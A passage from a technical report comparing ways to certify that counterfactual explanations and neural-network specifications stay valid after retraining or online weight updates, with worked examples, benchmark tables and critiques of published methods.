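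The formula comes from a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks about the lowest value in a sample. Fewer than a fraction R of all realizations score above the lowest sampled network only if all n draws come from the top-scoring fraction R, which happens with probability Rⁿ. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) had already applied this result to a fixed network with random inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses it to estimate the ranges of individual neurons, which tightens a verifier's linear bounds.

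The number of samples does not depend on the size of the network, so a much larger network than the diabetes classifier would need the same 1,378 forward passes. For the classifier, which has 1,377 parameters, these passes take about 1.8 million multiplications. The method also works for any architecture, because it does not require translating the network into linear constraints.

The debt and income model from the previous section has only two weights, so we can calculate the exact share of the box that rejects an explanation. δ is again 0.1, and debt stays at 0.7 in every row.

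| Income | Lowest score in the box | Realizations that reject | Chance that 1,378 samples all approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.14 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 0.84 | −0.014 | 0.42% | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | −0.005 | 0.05% | 48% |
| 0.86 | 0.004 | 0 | 100% |

At an income of 0.84, more than 99.5% of the realizations approve, so the explanation meets the target. The test still almost always rejects it, because a sample of 1,378 networks contains, on average, about six that do not approve. At 0.85, the explanation passes about half the time. A bank that repeats a failed test until it passes therefore loses the guarantee.

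The confidence limits how often the test accepts bad explanations, which is different from the probability that a particular accepted explanation is good. If nearly all the candidates are bad, the few bad ones that pass by luck can make up a large share of those accepted.

### Output ranges that straddle the threshold

As shown earlier, an exact output range that spans the threshold proves that an explanation is not Δ-robust for p = ∞, although Marzari and colleagues treat such cases as undecided even when discussing exact methods. The first three explanations in the table are examples, since the network with weights of 0.9 on income and −1.1 on debt rejects all of them.

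An exact range doesn't show what fraction of realizations reject the explanation. Half of them reject it at an income of 0.70 and one in 2,000 at 0.85, but the worst-case test rejects it in both cases. I think this is the better argument for sampling, since a bank may reasonably want to treat the two cases differently.

### Searching for the largest δ

APΔS can also estimate the largest δ that an explanation tolerates. It first tests δ = 0.0001 and returns zero if the explanation fails. Otherwise it doubles δ until a test fails. It then tests the midpoint between the largest δ that passed and the smallest that failed, and repeats this until the two are at most 0.0001 apart.

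For example, the search needs one initial test and 11 doublings to find a δ of about 0.115, and the last doubling fails at 0.2048. Ten halvings then shrink the gap from 0.1024 to 0.0001. The total is 22 tests and 30,316 sampled networks.

Marzari and colleagues state the confidence α for the result of the whole search, but their lemma covers only a single test. Each of the 22 tests could, by luck, pass a δ that misses the target. By the union bound, the chance of at least one such mistake is at most the sum of the chances for each test, 22 · 0.001 = 0.022. The guaranteed confidence for the search is therefore only 97.8%. Restoring it to 99.9% requires a chance of at most 0.001/22 per test, which raises the sample size from 1,378 to 1,995. The increase is modest because n grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

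The same problem arises when δ stays fixed and a program tries one explanation after another until one passes. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore drew a fresh sample after the search finished and tested the explanations again. On the diabetes data, explanations for 98.9% of requests passed this second check. On a wine quality dataset, the search returned explanations for 99.8% of requests, but only 78.0% of requests had one that passed the second check. Many that failed may still meet the 99.5% target, since an explanation that is invalid for 0.05% of realizations fails the test about half the time. A search that stops at its first success tends to return such borderline explanations.

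### Why sampling certifies larger changes

The two kinds of guarantee can differ greatly, as the first section's neuron with 100 inputs equal to 1 shows. With δ = 0.1, its sum can fall by 10 in the worst case. If each weight instead changes by an independent, uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, most of the changes cancel. Each change has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058, and the sum of all 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.58.

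As before, the sum starts at 5 and has to stay positive. At δ = 0.1 the worst-case test fails, but the sum becomes negative in fewer than one in 10¹⁵ realizations. The largest δ that passes the worst-case test is 5/100 = 0.05, but a search with 1,378 samples would typically end near 0.26. With m inputs, the worst case is √(3m) standard deviations from the mean, so the difference between the two methods grows with the number of weights.

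The difference is small when a network has few weights. Marzari and colleagues tested their method on a network with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and four weights. For an input of −2.57 and a target of R = 0.9, the search used 100,000 samples per test and returned δ = 0.115.

They checked this result with the interval splitting described earlier, which left about 8% of the pieces undecided after seven rounds. Even if the explanation failed for every network in those pieces, the total failures would stay below the permitted 10%.

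The sample supports a much stronger conclusion than this check draws from it. For R = 0.9, 875 samples are enough to reach the paper's required confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰. If 100,000 sampled networks all approve the explanation, then with confidence 0.999 fewer than 0.007% of the realizations reject it, so nearly all the networks in the undecided pieces must approve it too.

The extended version prints the weight intervals, so we can also calculate the worst case. The weights into the hidden neurons lie in [−0.48, −0.25] and [−0.99, −0.76], and the weights out of them in [−1.14, −0.91] and [0.69, 0.93]. With no biases, the lowest output is

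2.57 · (0.76 · 0.69 − 0.48 · 1.14) ≈ −0.06.

If the threshold is zero before the sigmoid, the explanation fails for networks in a small corner of the box, which sampling missed. The exact limit for δ is about 0.109, so the search overshot it by only about 6%.

On real datasets, the classifiers had more weights and the differences were larger. Marzari and colleagues took explanations from the MILP loop and searched for the largest δ with each test, using α = 0.999 and R = 0.995 for sampling.

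| Dataset | Parameters | Average largest δ, MILP | Average largest δ, sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 81 | 0.109 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| no2 | 145 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| SBA | 199 | 0.108 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| Credit | 371 | 0.054 | 0.15 | 2.8 |

Sampling is expected to give the larger δ, because every sampled network approves as long as δ is below the exact limit. The search therefore cannot end more than 0.0001 below that limit, and how far above it the search ends depends on α and R. At α = R = 0.6, a test needs only two networks, and the average δ on the diabetes data rises to 2.46.

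### Shorter and more typical explanations

Marzari and colleagues replaced the MILP test in Jiang and colleagues' loop with sampling, a less demanding test that lets the loop stop earlier. They kept the δ values from 2022 and generated 50 explanations per dataset. The outlier shares in the table are again derived from the average outlier scores.

| Dataset | δ | Distance, MILP | Distance, sampling | Outliers, MILP | Outliers, sampling | Valid after retraining, MILP | Valid after retraining, sampling |
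|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.212 | 0.077 | 74% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| no2 | 0.02 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SBA | 0.11 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 94% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 94% |

The improvement is largest on the diabetes and SBA data, where the MILP loop had produced mostly outliers. On the credit data, the distance hardly fell, and three of the 50 explanations failed after retraining. Marzari and colleagues write that their explanations are closer to the original inputs and more plausible without sacrificing robustness. The credit result doesn't quite support this, but the difference between three failures and none could easily be chance, especially with only one retrained network. Neither certificate covered the retrained networks, because some parameters had moved by more than δ on all four datasets.

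Sampling also works for networks too large for the integer program. Marzari and colleagues applied it to TabNet, a network for tabular data that uses attention to select features at each step. For networks with 31,000 to 41,000 parameters, computing a certified explanation took 5 to 11 seconds on average. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, up to 126,066.

Sampling can be slower for small networks. In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, APΔS averaged 3.9 seconds per request and RNCE averaged 0.26. RNCE tests the training points once per model and reuses the result, while APΔS draws new networks for every candidate. Of the 3,093 APΔS requests, 43 reached the 30-second limit without an explanation.

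### Random weights and retrained weights

The 99.5% in the guarantee is a share of the box's volume. Marzari and colleagues equate this share with the probability that retraining leaves the explanation valid. That would be correct if retraining picked a network uniformly at random from the box.

Training changes weights in a coordinated way. A gradient step on one example changes each of a neuron's weights in proportion to the input that weight multiplies. If all 100 inputs are 1, the weights all move by the same amount in the same direction. Changing each weight by −0.06 lowers the neuron's sum from 5 to −1. The resulting network is well inside the box for δ = 0.1, but uniform sampling would practically never produce one with a negative sum.

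Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that a model's parameters can change a lot while its predictions hardly change. They therefore assume that the changed models' average output at any given input equals the original model's output, and that the variance of their outputs is small near the data.

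Marzari and colleagues show that changes meeting the assumptions of Hamman and colleagues can fall outside any box. For example, max(0, 0.5 − max(0, x − θ)) is 0.5 for every x up to θ. If θ starts at the highest x in the data, raising it changes no prediction on the data, but θ eventually leaves any box. They also show that random changes within a box can break those assumptions by shifting the average output. At δ = 0.3, the average difference from the original output was between 0.11 and 0.21 on three datasets, with 1,000 networks per explanation. A probabilistic guarantee for one kind of change therefore does not carry over to the other.

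Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how APΔS explanations fare under other changes. They set δ to the largest parameter change in ten small trial updates of each model. Under random bounded changes to the parameters, 94% to 100% of the explanations stayed valid. The 94% result, on the breast cancer data, doesn't contradict the certificate, because the test changes went up to 0.05 while δ was below 0.008. The next table averages over all eight kinds of change in the benchmark and includes the nearest training point with the desired decision as a baseline.

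| Dataset | Valid, APΔS | Valid, RNCE | Valid, nearest point | Distance, APΔS | Distance, RNCE | Distance, nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 58.5% | 98.5% | 94.8% | 0.69 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Diabetes | 83.5% | 97.9% | 85.9% | 0.28 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Wine quality | 95.7% | 98.9% | 82.0% | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| HELOC | 94.7% | 99.2% | 83.1% | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

On the breast cancer data, only 11% of APΔS's explanations remained valid after training from a new starting point, and 16% after a change of architecture. RNCE did much better with a smaller δ of 0.005, but part of its advantage comes from using training points, which tend to lie further from the decision boundary. Choosing the nearest training point reached 94.8% on that dataset without any certificate.

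On the wine and HELOC data, APΔS beat the nearest training point at less than half the distance. The trial updates had produced a much larger δ for these datasets, between 0.034 and 0.050, which probably helped.

The sampling argument works for any distribution of networks. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) introduces BetaRCE, which lets the user define the set of models that might replace the current one and estimates the probability that an explanation stays valid across them. For their benchmark, Kostrzewa and Zięba gave BetaRCE 32 networks they had trained on resampled data. Its explanations stayed valid in more than 91% of cases for every dataset and kind of change, but their distances were two to four times those of APΔS's explanations.

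Each of these samples requires training a network, so the number of samples has to be small. If an explanation is valid for all 32 networks in a sample, the formula for APΔS supports only the claim that it is valid for at least 91% of such networks, with 95% confidence. Matching the 99.5% of networks and 99.9% confidence used in APΔS would take 1,378 training runs.

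## Networks that leave their intervals when retrained

A certificate for a weight box covers a retrained network only if no parameter has changed by more than δ. How useful the guarantee is to a loan applicant therefore depends on how δ compares with the changes that retraining causes.

### Two ways of choosing δ

If a bank fine-tunes its network on new data, it can measure how far the parameters move. In their 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues trained a network on half of each dataset, fine-tuned it five times on part of the other half, and averaged the distances (with p = ∞). The average rose with the amount of new data, up to about 0.3. They set δ to the average distance for 10% of the new data, which was between 0.04 and 0.091 depending on the dataset. A bank that knows how fast its data arrive could use such measurements to work out how large δ must be for its advice to last a year.

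An average is an odd choice for a bound because, unless all five distances are equal, at least one of the five networks lies outside the resulting box. Kostrzewa and Zięba instead used the largest change in ten trial updates. Even with that bound, if the real update resembles the trials, it has a one in eleven chance of moving some parameter further than all ten did. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 trial updates.

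Measuring δ doesn't work if the bank retrains from scratch, because the new parameters can be arbitrarily far from the old ones. Jiang and colleagues instead tuned δ on a validation set. They trained ten new networks, five on all the data and five on 99% of the original half. Starting from a small δ, they generated certified explanations and raised δ until every explanation was valid on all ten networks. This gave δ = 0.02 in the main benchmark, 0.015 for the Iris flowers and 0.040 for the California house prices.

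In the main benchmark, the tuned values match the parameter changes caused by fine-tuning on only about 2% of the new data. Jiang and colleagues take this to confirm that their test is conservative, since advice that holds for every network in a small box also holds after much larger changes.

But a δ tuned in this way no longer describes how far retraining moves the parameters. The certificate still holds inside the box, though the networks that the bank will run are probably outside it. The evidence that the advice remains valid for those networks comes from the ten validation networks. A bank could use the same method to tune any other setting that pushes explanations away from the decision boundary, without computing a certificate.

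### How far retraining moved the parameters

Marzari and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments and measured the largest change in any parameter after retraining on both halves of the data.

| Dataset | Certified δ | Largest measured change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| no2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| SBA | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 26 |

All four retrained networks were outside their boxes, but all 50 explanations that the MILP loop had certified for each dataset remained valid. Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case certificates may be too strict in practice.

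The neuron with 100 inputs equal to 1 shows how an explanation can remain valid so far outside the box. Its sum starts at 5 and must stay positive. With δ = 0.04, the lowest sum in the box is 1, reached when all 100 weights fall by 0.04. If retraining instead lowers only one weight, by 1.28, the network is far outside the box, but the sum is still 3.72. For this neuron, the certificate implies that the sum stays positive whenever the sizes of all the changes add up to at most 4. The measurements give only the largest change, so the credit network may have changed in a similar way, with a few large changes and many small ones.

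Other networks outside the box do fail, such as the one from the previous section in which all 100 weights fall by 0.06.

The experiment is weak evidence about retraining in general because it used only one retrained network per dataset and tested all 50 explanations on it. Even if we treat the four networks as random draws from one population, four successes show only, with 95% confidence, that at least 47% of retrained networks would keep all the explanations valid. The 2024 benchmark adds 15 retrained networks per dataset, and RNCE's explanations stayed valid on all of them.

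Distance from the decision boundary probably explains part of this. On the diabetes data, explanations from the loop around Proto were about half as far from the applicants as those from the MILP loop, and two of the Proto loop's 50 explanations failed after retraining.

### Why parameter distance can mislead

Swapping the two hidden neurons of the two-input network from the first section, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. But it changes each of the four incoming weights by 2 (from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1) and each of the four outgoing weights by 1 (from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0). With p = ∞, the distance between the two networks is therefore 2, which is 20 times the δ of 0.1 used in that example.

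If we swap only the outgoing weights, the new network reverses every decision. Its distance from the original is 1, which is smaller than the distance from the original to the network that behaves identically.

A larger box does not solve this, because any box that contains two networks also contains the network whose parameters are the averages of theirs. Averaging the original and the fully swapped network makes all four incoming weights 0, so both outputs are 0 for every input. A box that contains both networks therefore cannot be used to certify that one output exceeds the other.

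Larger networks have far more equivalent versions. The neurons in two hidden layers of 32 can be arranged in about 7 · 10⁷⁰ ways without changing the function, so there is little reason to expect training from a new starting point to end near the old parameters. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the parameter differences using ten networks trained from independent starting points. The largest difference was 0.62 to 0.71 on the breast cancer data and 0.89 to 0.96 on the diabetes data, about 80 to 100 times the changes in their trial updates. With these values as δ, the sampling method found no explanation for any of the 30 requests they tried.

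Reordering the new network's neurons to match the old ones before measuring can reduce the distance between the two networks. Reordering does not change the network's decisions, so if the reordered network lies inside the box, the certificate covers the new network too. The same is true of the rescaling described in the first section.

Parameter distance can also understate how much a network's output changes, because the effects of small weight changes compound across layers. Suppose every layer has 32 neurons and every weight is 1/32, so each neuron outputs the average of the layer before it. Raising every weight by 0.01 multiplies a positive signal by 1 + 32 · 0.01 = 1.32 in each layer. After five layers the signal is four times as large, and after ten it is 16 times as large.

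### Bounding changes in predictions instead

Hamman and colleagues let the parameters move freely and limit how much the predictions change. They write m(x) for the original model's probability of approving x, and M(x) for the retrained model's. They treat M as random, because retraining depends on things like the random seed and the exact data. A "naturally occurring" model change satisfies three conditions:

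- At every input x, the average of M(x) over the possible retrained models equals m(x).
- At inputs that resemble the data, the variance of M(x) is at most a small number ν.
- Between any two inputs, no model's output changes by more than γ times the distance between them (the Lipschitz condition).

The first two conditions imply that the old and new predictions on the data differ by at most √ν on average, which is 0.02 when ν = 0.0004.

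To test an explanation x, Hamman and colleagues draw k points x₁, …, xₖ around it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They define the explanation's stability as

R = average of [ m(xᵢ) − γ · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ].

Their theorem states that M(x) ≥ R − ε with probability at least

1 − exp( −kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²) ),

where γ_m is the original model's own Lipschitz constant. The proof has two steps. By the Lipschitz condition, M(x) is at least M(xᵢ) − γ · ‖x − xᵢ‖ for every sampled point, so it is also at least the average of these values. The proof then replaces the average of M(xᵢ) with the average of m(xᵢ), at a loss of at most ε.

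The replacement needs the further assumption that, for every retrained model, the expected difference from m around x is less than some ε′, which is less than half of ε. The theorem's conclusion comes mostly from this assumption. As σ approaches 0, all the sampled points move to x, R approaches m(x), and the probability of failure vanishes. The assumption then implies that M(x) is within ε′ of m(x), which is already stronger than the theorem's conclusion.

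In practice γ is unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace γ · ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|. The substitute is never larger than the original term, so the practical score can pass a threshold that R would fail, and the guarantee no longer applies. The score still works well as a heuristic. On 50 networks retrained from new starting points, it raised the share of valid explanations from 39% to 98% on the HELOC data and from 59% to 98% on the German credit data. The explanations' distances grew by factors of about 2.6 and 3.4, respectively.

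No such guarantee can cover targeted changes because, as Hamman and colleagues point out, one can always design a model that agrees with the original almost everywhere but reverses the decision at one chosen explanation. A box certificate covers even these changes, as long as the resulting network stays inside the box.

### Neither notion contains the other

As the previous section showed, a parameter can leave any box without changing a single prediction on the data, and random changes inside a box can shift the average output. Marzari and colleagues prove the second point with a network that computes

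y = max(0, x₁) − max(0, 0.6 · x₂),

which is 0.52 for the input [1, 0.8]. They let all six weights, including two that are zero, vary uniformly by up to 0.3 in either direction. The second neuron's total is then occasionally negative. ReLU replaces these negative totals with zero, which slightly raises the neuron's average value. Because this neuron enters the output with a negative weight, the average output falls to about 0.5199. (The paper says that the average is above 0.52, but the argument only needs the two to differ.)

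A difference of about 0.0001 is enough to violate the first condition, which requires exact equality. The violation can be larger. In experiments on three datasets, with δ between 0.05 and 0.3, a statistical test rejected equality for at least half of the explanations in every setting.

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also find the condition too strict and hard to verify. They require only that the root-mean-square difference between the old and new predictions over the data is small on average and varies little from one retrained model to another. This allows the new models to be systematically stricter than the old one. It also removes half of the incompatibility, because any random choice of networks from a box meets the looser definition if the definition's constants are large enough. This follows because predictions always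 lie between 0 and 1 and networks with bounded weights satisfy a common Lipschitz condition. The other half remains, because parameters can still leave every box.

The looser definition gives a weaker bound because the permitted change could be concentrated around the explanation. If the sampled points come from a region that holds 1% of the data, a root-mean-square change of 0.02 over all the data could be a change of 0.2 within that region. Xu and Wu's bound multiplies the permitted change by this same factor of ten. They prove the bound but do not test it on real models.

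### One benchmark for eight kinds of change

Researchers usually test a method against the kind of change it was built for, so scores for different methods can't be compared. In their September 2026 benchmark, Kostrzewa and Zięba generated each explanation once and tested it against all eight kinds of change. For each of four datasets, they trained five base networks from different starting points and made 25 changed versions of each for every kind of change. This gives 200 changed networks per base network and 1,000 per dataset. They didn't use any of the changed networks to generate explanations or tune the methods.

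| Kind of change | How they made it | Test predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | Drew a new training set with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Used other widths and depths | 4.69% |
| New starting point | Changed the random seed | 4.57% |
| Label changes | Flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels | 3.69% |
| Training settings | Changed the optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
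| Added data | Added 25% to 100% of a reserved set | 2.18% |
| Deleted data | Removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Moved the parameters in random directions, by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

The comparison covers six robust methods (ROAR, RBR, RobX, BetaRCE, RNCE and APΔS) and two baselines, Wachter's method and the nearest training point. Only RobX has not been described earlier in this report. It evaluates the current network at random points around a candidate and subtracts the standard deviation of the approval probabilities from their mean. If the result is below a threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby training point that meets the threshold. The next table shows the share of explanations that stayed valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change, with the average distance in brackets. The RobX results use the less demanding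 of its two thresholds.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobX | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| ROAR | 94.9% (1.23) | 93.2% (1.31) | 93.1% (0.41) | 92.7% (0.48) |
| RBR | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 76.5% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.49) |
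| Wachter | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |

These shares count only explanations that were valid on the base network, which makes ROAR look better. On the wine data, only 72.8% of its explanations were valid on that network, so only 67.8% of requests produced an explanation that was valid both before and after the change.

RobX has no certificate for parameter changes, but it did slightly better than RNCE on every dataset, and its explanations were at about the same distance or less on all but the breast cancer data. RNCE's certificate explains little of its result. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran RNCE with δ = 0.005, so only ten of the 200 changed networks per base network, those with random parameter changes of at most 0.005, are certain to be inside the box. They attribute RNCE's success on the retrained networks to the way they retrained them, and warn that another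 procedure could invalidate many of the same explanations without contradicting the certificate.

They conclude that guarantees for bounded parameter changes provide little information about retraining. The bounded changes were also random, so their effects rarely added up as they do in the worst case within a box.

The benchmark also shows that a change's effect on ordinary predictions can be a poor guide to its effect on explanations. Retraining from new starting points changed under 5% of test predictions on average, but it invalidated most of APΔS's explanations on the breast cancer data. These explanations were the closest to the original inputs, and networks that agree on most of the data can still disagree near the decision boundary. All the tests used small networks, numeric features and two classes.

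### Bayesian and ensemble methods

Two other papers from 2026 replace the box with a different description of possible networks. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, use a probability distribution over the parameters. They look for explanations to which this distribution gives a high average probability of the desired class, with little variance between networks. New data change the distribution. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, the average probability falls by at most

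2 · √(D/2).

An explanation that starts at 0.95 therefore stays above 0.5 if D is below about 0.101. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a quantity between 0 and 1, and removing it raises the limit on D to 0.405.

Even this sharper limit allows only tiny updates. Suppose the 1,377 parameters of the diabetes classifier have independent normal distributions, and an update shifts each mean by the same fraction of its standard deviation. D is then 1,377/2 times the square of that fraction, so each mean can shift by only about 2.4% of a standard deviation. Duell and Fan tested the bound by adding 1% of the training data at a time and updating only the last layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001. D stayed below 0.0005. The bound guaranteed probabilities of about 0.97 to 0.98, and the actual probabilities were above 0.997. They acknowledge that useful bounds require such small learning rates. Because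 D compares distributions over parameters, swapping hidden neurons can also make D large without changing any prediction.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, train 40 models on resampled data and use their average prediction at each training point to measure agreement. A generative model then learns what typical data look like at each level of agreement. To explain a decision, the method searches for a nearby, typical point at a chosen level, such as 90%. On the diabetes data, 99.4% of its explanations stayed valid for networks trained on a separate part of the data, compared with 85.5% for BetaRCE, but its explanations were about 1.6 times as far from the original points. The method has no formal guarantee, and Kostrzewa and colleagues note that its explanations may fail if the real change is unlike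 those represented by the 40 models.

### Checking a new network against the box

With a weight box, the bank specifies in advance the parameter changes under which its advice should remain valid, and it can check whether a new network's parameters lie inside the box. For the diabetes classifier, this takes 1,377 comparisons, one per parameter. The check requires neither the training data nor a record of the advice given. If all the parameters lie inside the box, every explanation the bank certified for that box is still valid.

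The bank cannot make such a check with the conditions of Hamman and colleagues, because they concern the average and variance over all the models that retraining could have produced, and the bank has only one of those models. It also cannot tell from a single new network whether an ensemble of 40 was representative.

A certificate is useful when the bank gives the advice, provided that the bank is prepared to reject or redo any update that leaves the box. Once the new network exists, the bank can check the old explanations without the box by running each one through the network. For a network outside the box, this is more informative than comparing parameters, but by then the applicant may have spent a year following the advice.

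The bank has to measure how far each parameter has moved from its value in the network that produced the advice, not in the latest version, because twelve monthly updates of up to 0.01 each can move a parameter by up to 0.12 in total. Instead of checking each update afterwards, a bank can constrain the training so that the parameters never leave a certified region, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do.

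## Checking a network that keeps being updated

Some networks change every few seconds. For example, a car's software can predict where other drivers are heading and adjust the predictor's weights to each driver's habits during the journey. Any update might make the predictions physically impossible, so Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, require a new proof after each update that the predictions are still possible, before any other system uses them.

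A specification consists of a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and the proof must show that every input in the first set gives an output in the second. In Wei and Liu's main experiment, a proof from scratch took 11.55 seconds on average, which is too long to wait between updates. With an interval network, one proof can cover many updates. If the interval network's output range lies within the permitted outputs, the car only has to check that each updated weight is still inside its interval.

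### Intervals around the current weights

Wei and Liu build on a method that cuts the input set into pieces, called branches, and applies interval propagation to each. In their example, the input runs from −5 to 3 and the output must stay between −2 and 12. A network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −2x) reproduces their numbers. Its true outputs run from 0 to 10, but propagation over the whole input set gives [0, 13], because it adds the first neuron's highest value (3, at x = 3) to the second's (10, at x = −5). Cutting the input set at −1 gives the ranges [2, 10] and [0, 5], both within the limits.

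If we widen all four weights by 0.1 in each direction and keep the biases at zero, the two ranges become [1.71, 11.55] and [0, 5.94], so the specification holds for the whole interval network. If an update changes the weight of −2 to −2.1, the old proof still applies. Widening by 0.13 would be too much, because the upper end of the first range would then be 5 · 2.13 · 1.13 ≈ 12.03. Splitting the input set into more branches would not help, since one of the networks in the box actually outputs 12.03 at x = −5.

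Wider intervals allow more updates but make the proof harder. Wei and Liu set the width separately for each layer, at five times the largest change that a single update makes to that layer's weights. Each weight therefore stays within its interval for at least five updates, even if every update moves it as far as possible in the same direction. In their main experiment, the largest change from a single update in any layer was about 0.0005.

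When a weight leaves its interval, the earlier proof no longer covers the network, though the updated network may still satisfy the specification. The algorithm then builds a new interval network around the current weights and verifies it. If the new network violates the specification, the system has to stop and repair it, which Wei and Liu leave to future work.

### How much time the intervals saved

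The network in the main experiment predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The specification limits the predicted velocities and the changes between them. Wei and Liu divided the input set into 250 branches and verified the network at 100 consecutive time steps. They also tested an image classifier. The table gives the average time per update.

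| Case | From scratch | Reusing the old branches | Reusing branches, with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion predictor, all layers change | 11.55 s | 3.90 s | 0.43 s |
| Motion predictor, only the last layer changes | 11.40 s | 3.94 s | 0.38 s |
| Image classifier | 74.8 s | 24.3 s | 7.8 s |

The intervals alone made verification about nine times faster in the first case, ten times in the second and three times for images. The paper's headline figure of up to 100 times comes from the second case, where another method also stores the bounds for the unchanged layers. With all the methods combined, verification took 0.12 seconds.

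The paper reports that verifying an interval network takes as long as verifying an ordinary one. If so, these averages suggest that the motion predictor's parameters left their intervals about once every nine updates.

Reusing old branches and adding intervals lost little precision. To measure this, Wei and Liu drew random points from the input set and counted how many fell in a branch that the method had verified. The share was 93.70% when verifying from scratch, 93.67% when reusing the old branches, and 93.14% when also using intervals. About 6% of the input set remained unverified even without intervals, so none of these methods proved the full specification. For the image classifier, they report only times.

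They also tried intervals of up to 20 times the largest change. At about five times, verification was already much faster and the verified share had hardly fallen. The speed-up was smaller when the weights changed faster. It also varied with the network's depth, which they attribute to the front layers changing the most.

Even with an average of 0.43 seconds, there can be a wait of about four seconds whenever the algorithm needs a new interval network. Wei and Liu therefore build the next one in the background. Suppose building takes T seconds, and the intervals are wide enough for L seconds of updates, counted from when building starts. Each interval network is then usable for L − T seconds, so always having a usable network requires at least T/(L − T) processes working in rotation. With one update per second, L = 5 and T = 3.9, that means four processes. If T is as large as L, no number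 of processes is enough. The paper's formula gives more processes for a larger L, which cannot be right, because wider intervals last longer.

### Other ways to reuse a proof

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store bounds on the neurons instead of the weights. The original proof gives a set of possible values after each layer. For the updated network, they check separately whether each layer, or group of layers, still maps the set before it into the set after it. These checks can run in parallel. On a network that steers a one-tenth-scale car, checking a fine-tuned version took between 4% and 38% of the original verification time.

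This takes more computation than comparing weights, but it can accept much larger changes. For example, the neuron from the first section has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, so raising one weight by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The new weights are far outside a box with δ = 0.1, but the neuron's value is still within its old bounds.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) instead reuses the way the old proof split the problem into cases. Its verifier starts from a modified version of the old tree of cases and prioritises the kinds of split that worked well before.

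Trying to reuse proofs can also slow verification down. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a fixed network with changing inputs. The verifier proves that all values within certain ranges at an intermediate layer lead to a correct output, then stores those ranges. The proof for a new set of inputs can stop at that layer if the ranges it produces there lie inside the stored ones. When this hardly ever happened, looking for matches made verification up to 14% slower. For an interval network, comparing the updated weights with the intervals takes very little time, so the main risk is that the weights move outside them soon after the network is built.

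### Starting from the specification

Wei and Liu choose a width and then check whether the specification holds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for the largest region of parameters in which the specification holds, and then keep every update inside it. The region does not depend on the new data or the training algorithm.

They call such a region a locally invariant domain. For a network with parameters θ, it is a connected set T of parameter vectors that contains θ and satisfies

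average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ c for every θ′ in T.

φ scores the network on an input x with the correct answer y, and lower scores are better. The average is over the distribution the examples come from. In the experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy, so c = 0.1 would guarantee an accuracy of at least 90%.

For one neuron, we can find the region by hand. Suppose it predicts a car's speed a few seconds from now as w · x, where x is the current speed in metres per second and w = 1. The specification requires the prediction to be between 8 and 25 for every x from 10 to 20. The lowest prediction is 10w, so w must be at least 0.8. The highest is 20w, so w can be at most 1.25. The largest locally invariant domain is therefore [0.8, 1.25].

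Then a driver accelerates from 20 to 28. Fitting this example exactly would take w = 1.4, which breaks the specification. Clipping moves w to the nearest end of the interval, 1.25. The prediction for this driver improves from 20 to 25, and the specification still holds. The specification does not cover speeds above 20, so the clipped network may predict 37.5 at x = 30.

In a network with many parameters, clipping also moves each parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint. The result is the point in the box closest to the unclipped parameters in Euclidean distance. Clipping can happen after every training step or once at the end of training.

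### Searching for the largest box

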